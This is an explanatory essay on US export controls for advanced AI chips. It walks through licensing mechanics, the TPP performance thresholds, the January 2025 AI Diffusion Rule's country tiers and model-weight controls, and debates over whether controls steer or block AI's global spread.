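# Can US export controls steer the spread of AI instead of blocking it?

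## What the United States controls and how a licence works

An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send a listed item abroad, re-send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new holder within a foreign country. In October 2022 the United States imposed such controls on the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and it has revised them repeatedly since. China is the main target. Since 2025 the US government has also promoted American chips, cloud services and AI models to friendly governments, and the Commerce Department is involved in both the restrictions and the promotion.

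The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. When it announced its newest rule, it said the United States wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes" and wants to keep sensitive technology out of uses that threaten its national security (BIS, 2026). How far the government can do both depends partly on which chips and buyers the rules cover, and on what happens when a seller applies for a licence.

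### Why a few firms' chips matter

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Both training a model and using it to answer questions consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. Chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do huge numbers of these calculations in parallel, and developers of the largest models link thousands of these chips together in data centres.

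Few companies can supply such chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four American firms (Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Broadcom) and two South Korean ones (Samsung and SK Hynix) as the leading producers of advanced semiconductors. About as few companies supply the software and equipment needed to design and make these chips. Chip designers depend on software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and factories depend on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and other tools from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States.

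Memory also limits how fast AI chips run, because even a fast processor sits idle if data arrives too slowly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips in layers close to the processor. According to CSIS, three firms held the whole market for this memory in 2023, with SK Hynix at 53 percent, Samsung at 38 and Micron at 9. In 2024 the United States barred sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of this memory.

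### Why US law covers chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a batch can travel from Taiwan to a customer in a third country without entering the United States. US authority over that batch starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains how that authority works. The Act empowers the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. The department may keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and require a licence to export, re-export or transfer anything on it. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

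The foreign direct product rule extends those regulations to goods made in other countries. The version for advanced chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has three conditions.

- **Origin.** The chip must be the immediate product of specified technology or software under US control, such as design software. Alternatively, it must come from a factory where the plant itself, or some piece of equipment essential to production, is the product of specified US technology or software. Testing machines count as equipment.
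- **Performance.** The chip must meet the thresholds in the control list's entries for advanced chips and computers.
- **Destination.** The seller must have "knowledge" that the chip, or a product containing it, is going to a place the rule covers.

American companies supply so much of the world's design software and factory equipment that nearly all leading-edge plants meet at least one of the origin tests. The destination condition at first covered only chips bound for China and Macau, but BIS widened it in October 2023 and again in January 2025. The November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

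A chip that meets all three conditions is "subject to" the American regulations, but its seller does not necessarily need a licence. Whether the seller needs one depends on the chip's classification, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

### Measuring a chip

The first controls, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips bound for China, computers containing them, and some of the machines used to make such chips. According to CSIS, a chip met the threshold only if its processing power reached 4,800 on the scale explained below and its connections to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections.

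A year later BIS dropped the connection test. Its replacement, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), rests on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication followed by one addition), in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets normally include that doubling, so multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives the same result. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

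Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on a single scale. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, makes a convenient yardstick. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800

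Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The rule uses the lower speed, for dense calculations.

Dividing any later threshold by 15,800 gives its equivalent in H100s. The 4,800 line is about three tenths of an H100. The 21,000 ceiling in the January 2026 rule on sales to China is about 1.3 H100s. The 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule, which adds up the computing power a data centre provides to certain customers, is about 760 H100s. These conversions compare only arithmetic performance. Two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in memory, which is why the January 2026 rule has a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

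TPP alone would also miss small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in larger numbers. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres (counting only circuitry made with modern, non-planar transistors). The control list entry for chips, numbered 3A090, combines the two measures:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
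| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. At 500 square millimetres, the density falls to 4 and the chip moves to 3A090.b, the part of the entry with easier terms. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and the entry no longer covers the chip. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, stay outside the entry as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

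### One sale, step by step

Suppose a seller in the United States wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Kazakhstan.

The seller starts by classifying the product. Every entry on the Commerce Control List has an export control classification number, or ECCN. The H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, belongs in 3A090.a. Computers built around such chips fall under 4A090. Some products, such as encryption equipment, are classified elsewhere on the list but contain a chip above the thresholds. BIS created sub-entries ending in ".z" for these products, so that a controlled chip remains controlled when it is part of another product.

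Whether the seller needs a licence also depends on the destination. The October 2023 rule required one for destinations in three US country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It exempted any also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners. By CSIS's count, the rule extended the requirement to 43 countries beyond China. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so the seller needs a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand have also needed one since November 2026.

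The seller must then check where the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. If they are in a D:5 country, the customer needs a licence for these chips wherever in the world it wants them. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 2026 cited by the House Select Committee on China. A Chinese group therefore needs a licence to use these chips in a data centre in France, just as it does in Kazakhstan. The seller must also check the Entity List, on which BIS names particular organisations that need licences of their own.

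The intended use can trigger a licence requirement even when the product and destination do not. Separate rules cover supercomputers, advanced chip-making and military uses in certain countries, and the November 2026 rule adds one for data centres that rent out computing power. Whether these rules apply depends on what the seller knows. BIS publishes "red flags", signs that a sale may not be what it appears, and added five in October 2023.

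Some sales can avoid the full licensing procedure. The October 2023 rule created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b but not those in 3A090.a, such as the H100. BIS can also vet customers in advance and approve them as validated end users, who may then receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

Our seller can use neither route, so it files an application through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. According to the National Law Review, an application usually identifies the exporter, the item and quantity, the recipient and the recipient's owners. It also includes a statement of how the recipient will use the item, with contracts and data sheets attached. As of August 2026, the applicant also had to give the chips' combined TPP, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. For 1,000 H100s, that is about 15.8 million.

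BIS often consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments before it decides. The regulations give it 90 days to process most applications or refer them onward. Shipping Solutions, an export software vendor, says the average wait across all export licences is two to three months. BIS can grant the licence, with or without conditions, announce that it intends to refuse, or return the application without acting on it.

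The reviewers do not begin from a blank page. Each kind of sale has a review policy that tells them which way to lean, and the same 1,000 chips can fall under any of three policies depending on the buyer:

- **Presumption of approval.** BIS expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to. The October 2023 rule set this policy for a company like the Kazakh one, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
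- **Presumption of denial.** BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant can change its mind. This applies if the data centre in Kazakhstan belongs to a Chinese group.
- **Case-by-case review.** BIS weighs the application with no stated lean. Since January 2026 this has been the policy for H100s going from the United States to a buyer inside China, if the seller meets a list of conditions.

A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, but it still discourages companies from applying. When BIS moved those Chinese sales from that presumption to case-by-case review, it estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that it would receive 100 more applications a year.

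Outsiders see little of this because the law requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential, with limited exceptions for congressional committees, unless it decides that release is in the national interest. Even after a shipment is approved, the Kazakh company may need another licence to re-export the chips or pass them to another firm.

### The main steps since 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS controls exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips.
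- **October 2023:** BIS replaces the connection-speed test with performance density, extends the licence requirement to dozens more countries and begins to look at where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- **January 2025:** In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced AI models.
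- **May 2025:** Two days before companies have to comply, the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- **July 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14320, which directs the Commerce Department to set up a programme promoting exports of American AI.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable or weaker chips.
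- **November 2026:** BIS requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

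## What it means to steer AI's spread, and what has to be true for it to work

A licence system for chips can be used to block AI's spread or to steer it. Blocking means using controls to reduce the total AI capability that reaches other countries, as the United States would do if it kept nearly all its advanced chips at home. Steering means using controls and incentives to change who gets that capability, and from whom, without much reducing the total. For example, the United States would be steering if it denied chips to a company that supplies the Chinese military and those chips went to a bank in Brazil instead.

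Delaying a rival is different from both steering and blocking. A delay changes when the rival gets a capability, whether or not partner countries gain anything. Defenders of the controls often claim that they both steer AI's spread and delay China. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that controls "steer access away from high-risk users and jurisdictions" and also slow China's progress. But the United States could slow China by two years and still see partner countries turn to other suppliers, or it could win those countries over while China caught up using its own chips.

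A single rule can block some users and steer others. With the 1,000 H100s bound for Kazakhstan, BIS leans towards approving a Kazakh buyer and refusing a Chinese-owned one. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the whole world this way. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it left close allies almost unrestricted and kept the existing ban on arms-embargoed countries. Most shipments to the many countries in between were allowed, but sellers faced extra scrutiny for very large chip clusters and could not supply the largest at all. The November 2026 rule also sorts buyers, partly by country and partly by whom their data centres serve.

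### Control, diffusion and leverage

In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics and identified three strategies in the American debate.

Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies, such as Australia, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The group would exclude India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Supporters tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years. If they are right, even a short lead matters a great deal, and it is risky to put the technology in a Gulf data centre, which the host government could steal from or seize. They also worry that every new country in the race leaves less time for safety testing.

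Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and quickly. They often expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and think the country that uses it throughout its economy will gain most. Switching costs are high in cloud computing and software, so the first supplier into a market may keep it. Supporters also point to Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British firms and helped their foreign competitors, and to American limits on satellite exports, which may have helped rival space industries grow.

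Supporters of leverage would trade access for concessions. Some want only concessions about AI, such as secure storage of model weights, reports of AI incidents or registries showing where chips are. Others would ask for almost anything, including a break with the Chinese technology company Huawei, military basing rights or votes at the United Nations. Access is hard to value, so a government could give away a strategic technology for too little, or ask for so much that it loses the sale, perhaps to China.

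Steering combines parts of all three. The Carnegie Endowment article of May 2025 recast them as control, promotion and leverage, aims that one policy has to balance. It favoured keeping some version of country groups because pursuing any one aim alone had a serious drawback. Heavy control would shut American companies out of foreign markets, unrestricted promotion would let smuggling continue, and pure bargaining would require more negotiations than the State and Commerce Departments could handle.

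Fedasiuk (2026) proposes a simpler version in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. America supplies the world's advanced computing power and, Fedasiuk argues, should export it, "just not to China". This would avoid insulting most countries by ranking them. Officials would still have to decide what counts as China, since a Chinese group can rent chips in Malaysia or build a data centre in France. GovAI, a British research organisation, likewise argues in *Export Controls and Export Promotion* that denying China chips and strengthening industry at home may not be enough, and that the United States should promote its AI abroad.

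The debate was still unresolved in December 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, but presented a middle path as more likely than either.

### Where the power to refuse comes from

To steer AI's spread, a state must be able to refuse access in a way that hurts those it refuses. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains when a state can do this. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

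A state needs both authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. With its allies, the United States could monitor users of SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers, and cut them off. It could also collect information on the internet, but it had no institutions that could make American companies cut off other countries.

Advanced chips fit the chokepoint half of this theory well. American law covers chips made in Taiwan, and refusing licences is part of BIS's job. The market is also concentrated enough. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and he puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85 percent. Chips fit the panopticon half less well, because a chip maker may learn little about a chip after delivery, whereas SWIFT handles a message for each transfer that banks arrange through it.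 A cloud company sees more than a chip maker because it still runs the chips its customers use.

This power has limits. Oil has so many suppliers that no state controls a chokepoint in the market. Using a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States cut off the Chinese firm ZTE, Beijing began to rethink its dependence on foreign chip makers. They consider allies the greater danger, because allies are better able to build alternatives. China controls chokepoints too, including about 90 percent of rare-earth refining by Fishman's figures. Farrell argues in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that America must now adapt to a world in which other powers can use chokepoints against it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses the history of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated controls during the Cold War, to question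 whether controls on China can be as effective as their advocates say.

### Five premises

The case for steering rests on five premises:

1. The government can tell high-risk users from safe ones at tolerable cost.
2. Users it refuses cannot get equivalent computing power through leakage or backfill.
3. Buyers who pass the screening still prefer the American offer after the cost and delay.
4. The government can check and enforce its conditions after delivery.
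5. Adoption brings lasting benefits that outweigh buyers' wish to escape American leverage.

Sorting buyers is difficult because smugglers' front companies try to look like ordinary customers. Lists of risky countries help only until the smugglers move. The United States imposed export controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because chips sent there were going on to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment expected new controls there to push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Examining every buyer individually would avoid this problem, but it is slow. Four departments can vote against a licence, and a dispute can in theory go to the president. With thousands of applications, the government could unintentionally stop exports.

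### How much a refusal denies

Even if officials identify a high-risk user correctly, that user may get computing power another way. Suppose the United States withholds D chips. A share L of that number leaks through to the refused users anyway, by smuggling or rental, and rival producers backfill a share B, counted in chips of equal performance. Then:

effective denial = D(1 − L − B)

With invented values of D = 1 million, L = 15 percent and B = 35 percent:

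1,000,000 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.35) = 500,000

Perfect enforcement against smuggling and rental would raise this only to 650,000, because backfill would remain. To reduce backfill, the United States has to restrict something else, such as the equipment rivals need to make chips.

Backfill is also hard to measure because it should include only the supply that replaces withheld chips, not what rivals would have supplied anyway. FDD points out that China's state chip fund dates from 2014, well before the controls. According to Winter-Levy, advocates of diffusion reply that losing American supply speeds up the development of independent chip industries.

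For now, China makes few AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts China's output at 1 to 4 percent of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Feith (2026) said in Senate testimony that China's best chips were falling further behind. But B is a share of D, the number of chips withheld, which may be a small part of American output. If the United States made 10 million chips and withheld 1 million, Chinese output at 4 percent of the American level would be 400,000 chips, or as much as 40 percent of D.

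Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises the more basic objection that chips matter less as developers find ways to do more with each one. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. FDD answers that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips from before the controls or on chips rented abroad, and that smuggled chips arrive in batches too small and irregular for large training runs. More efficient methods do make a chip shortage less of an obstacle to reaching a given level of ability. They do less to close the gap with American developers, who can use the same methods on more chips.

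Whether a refusal steers chips or blocks them also depends on whether chips are scarce. If buyers are queuing for chips, the 850,000 that do not leak go to other buyers. If the seller has chips to spare, other buyers already have all they want, so the seller loses 850,000 sales. The table uses the same invented numbers and assumes the rival's 350,000 chips are extra production.

| Change compared with no control | Market short of chips | Market in surplus |
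| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk users | −500,000 | −500,000 |
| All other buyers | +850,000 | 0 |
| World total | +350,000 | −500,000 |

High-risk users lose the same amount in both markets, but others gain only in the first. The 2026 market looks like the first. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, chip production began to limit the AI buildout that year. Sobolik, in *We Should Starve Adversaries AI Compute*, cites strong demand to argue that the controls do not seem to be materially harming Nvidia.

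A shortage does not guarantee steering, though. If the next buyer in the queue is in Texas, refusing an export reduces the computing power available abroad. This is blocking, even though Nvidia loses nothing. Partner countries benefit only if they are near the front of the queue.

### What screening costs the buyers who pass

Delays are expensive for data-centre owners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. An export licence typically takes two to three months. If waiting for one delayed the opening by three months, the owner would lose about $178 million, a little under 2 percent of the project's value.

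Many buyers could avoid even that by applying early, because companies usually install the chips at the end of construction. The same researchers estimate that a project takes from 22 months in the UAE to 42 months in Germany.

So an ordinary wait is unlikely to drive many buyers to a worse chip, but an unpredictable one might. Even after G42, an Emirati technology company, had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment, Microsoft had to wait for licences for their partnership while the two governments negotiated. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government pointed to the delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability.

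Chatham House makes a similar complaint about US policy as a whole. The Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress was trying to tighten them, which left partner countries unable to plan. Some of those countries also bear costs as suppliers. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must offset the uneven losses its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last.

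### After the chips arrive

Before delivery, the United States can enforce its conditions by refusing to ship. Afterwards, it depends on inspections, reports from the operator and the host government's cooperation. Winter-Levy notes that supporters of control see Egypt's 1956 seizure of the Suez Canal as a precedent for the worst case. More ordinary failures, such as a condition that nobody checks, are more likely. Congress has considered one partial remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations.

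The seller still has some power after the sale, because chips wear out or fall behind newer ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres replace chips and servers every three to six years, and note that a model running in a local data centre also becomes outdated without updates from its provider. An owner who wants the next generation therefore has a reason to keep its promises about the current one, but a front company that plans to sell its chips once and close does not.

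Repeat business is also a large part of what the United States hopes to gain from adoption. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht lists the potential gains as lasting revenue, less room for future Chinese exports, and American products that improve as more people use them. Farrell and Newman's theory partly supports this hope, since established networks are hard for any one user to leave.

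A country can adopt one part of the American AI stack without the rest. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, shows that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a way to spread. Chip sales alone may therefore bring revenue and some leverage over hardware while users get accustomed to Chinese software.

Buyers also worry about dependence, because a country that rents its AI from abroad can lose access through sanctions, export controls or a change in a company's policy. Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (August 2026) reported on a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Such pressure might keep some countries out of Chinese projects, but New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* warns that the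 American strategy also gives allies a reason to hedge by building parallel ties with China. The United States will probably have more success with demands that protect the chips, such as a ban on resale, than with unrelated demands, because buyers can see the purpose of protecting the chips.

### What would count as evidence

Each premise implies something that researchers could observe, at least in principle.

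| Premise | Evidence for steering | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting buyers | Approved customers rarely divert chips | Smuggling moves to whichever country has the loosest rules |
| Denying high-risk users | Their computing power falls well below what they would otherwise have had | Smuggled, rented and rival chips fill most of the gap |
| Keeping approved buyers | They complete their purchases and come back | They cancel or choose rivals because of licensing |
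| Enforcing conditions | Inspectors find the chips in place, and violators lose access | Nobody checks, or violations bring no penalty |
| Lasting adoption | Partner countries renew contracts and also buy American cloud services and models | They run Chinese models on American chips or pay for replacements |

*America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, lists three goals for the government's promotion scheme: to make America a stronger supplier of AI to the world, to draw partner countries into its ecosystem and to counter China's growing influence in technology. The number of deals or chips sold would be a poor measure of success on its own, because demand for AI is rising almost everywhere. FDD cites Nvidia's market value of about $4 trillion in 2025 as a sign that controls were not holding back American suppliers. That is a fair point about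 Nvidia, but the company could be just as valuable if every chip refused to a foreign buyer went to an American one.

A better test would compare similar countries before and after a rule change that affected only some of them. If steering works, computing power in partner countries should keep growing at close to its previous rate while high-risk users fall behind. If both groups slow down, the controls are mostly blocking AI's spread.

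## Sorting buyers by country: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule could have provided such a comparison. It gave Spain nearly unlimited access to American AI chips and capped sales to Portugal, though both belong to the European Union and NATO. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set out how much American computing power buyers in each country could get until the end of 2027, and on what terms.

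### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send the H100 and other chips covered by 3A090.a anywhere in the world, but it relaxed that requirement more for some countries than for others.

- **Favoured destinations.** There were 18: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based in one of these places could receive any number of chips there without a licence. It had to certify, among other things, that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.
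- **Arms-embargoed countries.** Country Group D:5 and Macau kept the existing presumption of denial.
- **The middle group.** This was everyone else. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, it put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same category as Yemen.

Whether a company needed a licence depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A Polish company's data centre in Berlin still needed one, although BIS would lean towards granting it.

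Buyers in the middle group faced these limits:

| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders without a licence, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to each country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same total if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
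| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, slower chips.

Approval as a national validated end user covered only one country. BIS set these companies' ceilings about 12 months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

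Companies from the United States and the favoured destinations could instead apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval let them build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than all buyers in Poland combined could obtain under ordinary licences.

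### One company, three orders

Suppose a Polish data-centre company had placed three orders for H100s under the rule.

The company first buys 1,500 H100s. They total about 23.7 million TPP, which is below the small-order limit, so it needs no licence. It has to buy directly from the exporter and certify that its purchases for the year stay within the limit. The exporter has to notify BIS before shipping, because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. None of these chips count towards Poland's total. The Kazakh company that needed a licence for 1,000 H100s under the October 2023 rule could have used this exemption too, so the new rule was looser for some buyers.

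Next the Polish company wants another 20,000 chips, about 317 million TPP. It needs a licence, and the application must include a firm purchase order so that BIS can count the chips against Poland's total. BIS favours approval, but the order would use 40 percent of Poland's three-year total. If competitors have already taken 35,000 chips, only 15,000 remain, and BIS will refuse anything beyond that unless the Polish government negotiates a higher total.

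The last order, for 100,000 chips, comes to 1.58 billion TPP. That is twice Poland's total, so the company has to become a national validated end user. It must show that it has no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts, and that it no longer depends on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. BIS also wants a list of the company's customers, an inventory twice a year and a way to verify that the chips are still in Poland, such as timing signals to nearby secure servers.

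According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), once the company is approved, its chips count against its own ceiling instead of the country's total. The ceiling applies to everything it has installed. Including the 21,500 chips from its earlier orders, the company would have about 1.92 billion TPP, which the schedule does not allow until the second quarter of 2026.

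The company could also lease its building to an American cloud company with universal status instead of owning the chips itself. CSIS expected many operators to do this, because they would have loans to repay even if their data centres had no chips.

### The control on model weights

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS worried that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that anyone who held them could more easily remove a model's safeguards.

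BIS would normally bar organisations from outside the United States and the favoured destinations from receiving these weights. Companies from those places could store the weights in most other countries if the site met security standards. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. The rule put no new restrictions on customers using the models over the internet.

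The threshold is a quantity of training, so converting it into H100s requires an assumption about time. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, then 10²⁶ operations take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.9 million H100-days

A cluster of 1,700 H100s, the small-order limit, would need nearly five years to train a model at the threshold. A cluster of 50,000 would need about two months, so the cap on licensed sales could not have stopped a determined middle-group government that gathered all its country's chips in one place. The cap could only have kept that government behind developers with larger clusters.

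BIS exempted published weights. It knew of no published model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as published ones improved. CSIS warned that the exemption gave middle-group developers a reason to publish their models and build on open ones, an area where China was becoming the leader. But many of these developers would have had to rent chips to train a model above the threshold, and a cloud company might have turned away a customer who could only promise to publish afterwards.

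### What the designers were trying to do

BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, which was a reason to require licences everywhere. But it also believed that American developers would need large data centres abroad, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore left small purchases and online access mostly unrestricted and focused its controls on the largest clusters.

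The rule would have steered middle-group customers towards American cloud companies and some data-centre projects towards favoured countries. CSIS expected Australia to gain most, partly by attracting projects planned for Malaysia. The rule would also have blocked the largest clusters in most of the world, whoever the customer was.

The limits on cloud companies would have required little change from the industry as a whole, because they roughly matched the existing distribution of data centres. CSIS cited figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that together with the favoured destinations it had more than three quarters. The limits were more restrictive for individual companies with big plans in one country. For example, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would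 probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit.

### The computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States had ranked countries in this way before. In October 1995 President Clinton announced four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, and they took effect the following January. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing. Israel and India were in tier 3 with Russia and China, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000).

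The tiers cut paperwork at first. GAO reported in 1998 that approved licences for these computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But companies had to take over some of the screening that officials had done.

The thresholds, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), soon fell behind the technology. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how often the government had to raise them. A civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, above 28,000 in August 2000 and above 190,000 in 2002. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 limit.

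Buyers could also get around the thresholds by linking machines that needed no licence. GAO concluded in 2000 that controlling individual machines did not work, after finding that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the tier 3 threshold at the time.

The AI Diffusion Rule avoided that mistake by adding up the TPP of all the chips a customer or country received. To evade the limits, a buyer would have had to split its purchases among several companies, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that shell companies could each use the small-order exemption. BIS counted a parent's subsidiaries together, but 30 shells that hid their common owner could have collected about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's licensed total for three years. The Carnegie Endowment proposed lowering the exemption to about 300 H100s and then doubling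 it each year for three years.

The rule only partly addressed the problem of ageing thresholds. The ceiling for national validated end users rose eightfold over the schedule, but the cap on each country's total stayed the same until the end of 2027. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. Those chips would do as much arithmetic as the 50,000 H100s, so the cap would have stayed the same in absolute terms but shrunk relative to what leading developers were using.

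### Objections

Some of the strongest protests came from allies. The rule favoured only ten of the EU's 27 members as destinations. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the European Commission's response on the day of the announcement, described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that the rule treated NATO allies unequally. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the rule could disrupt plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

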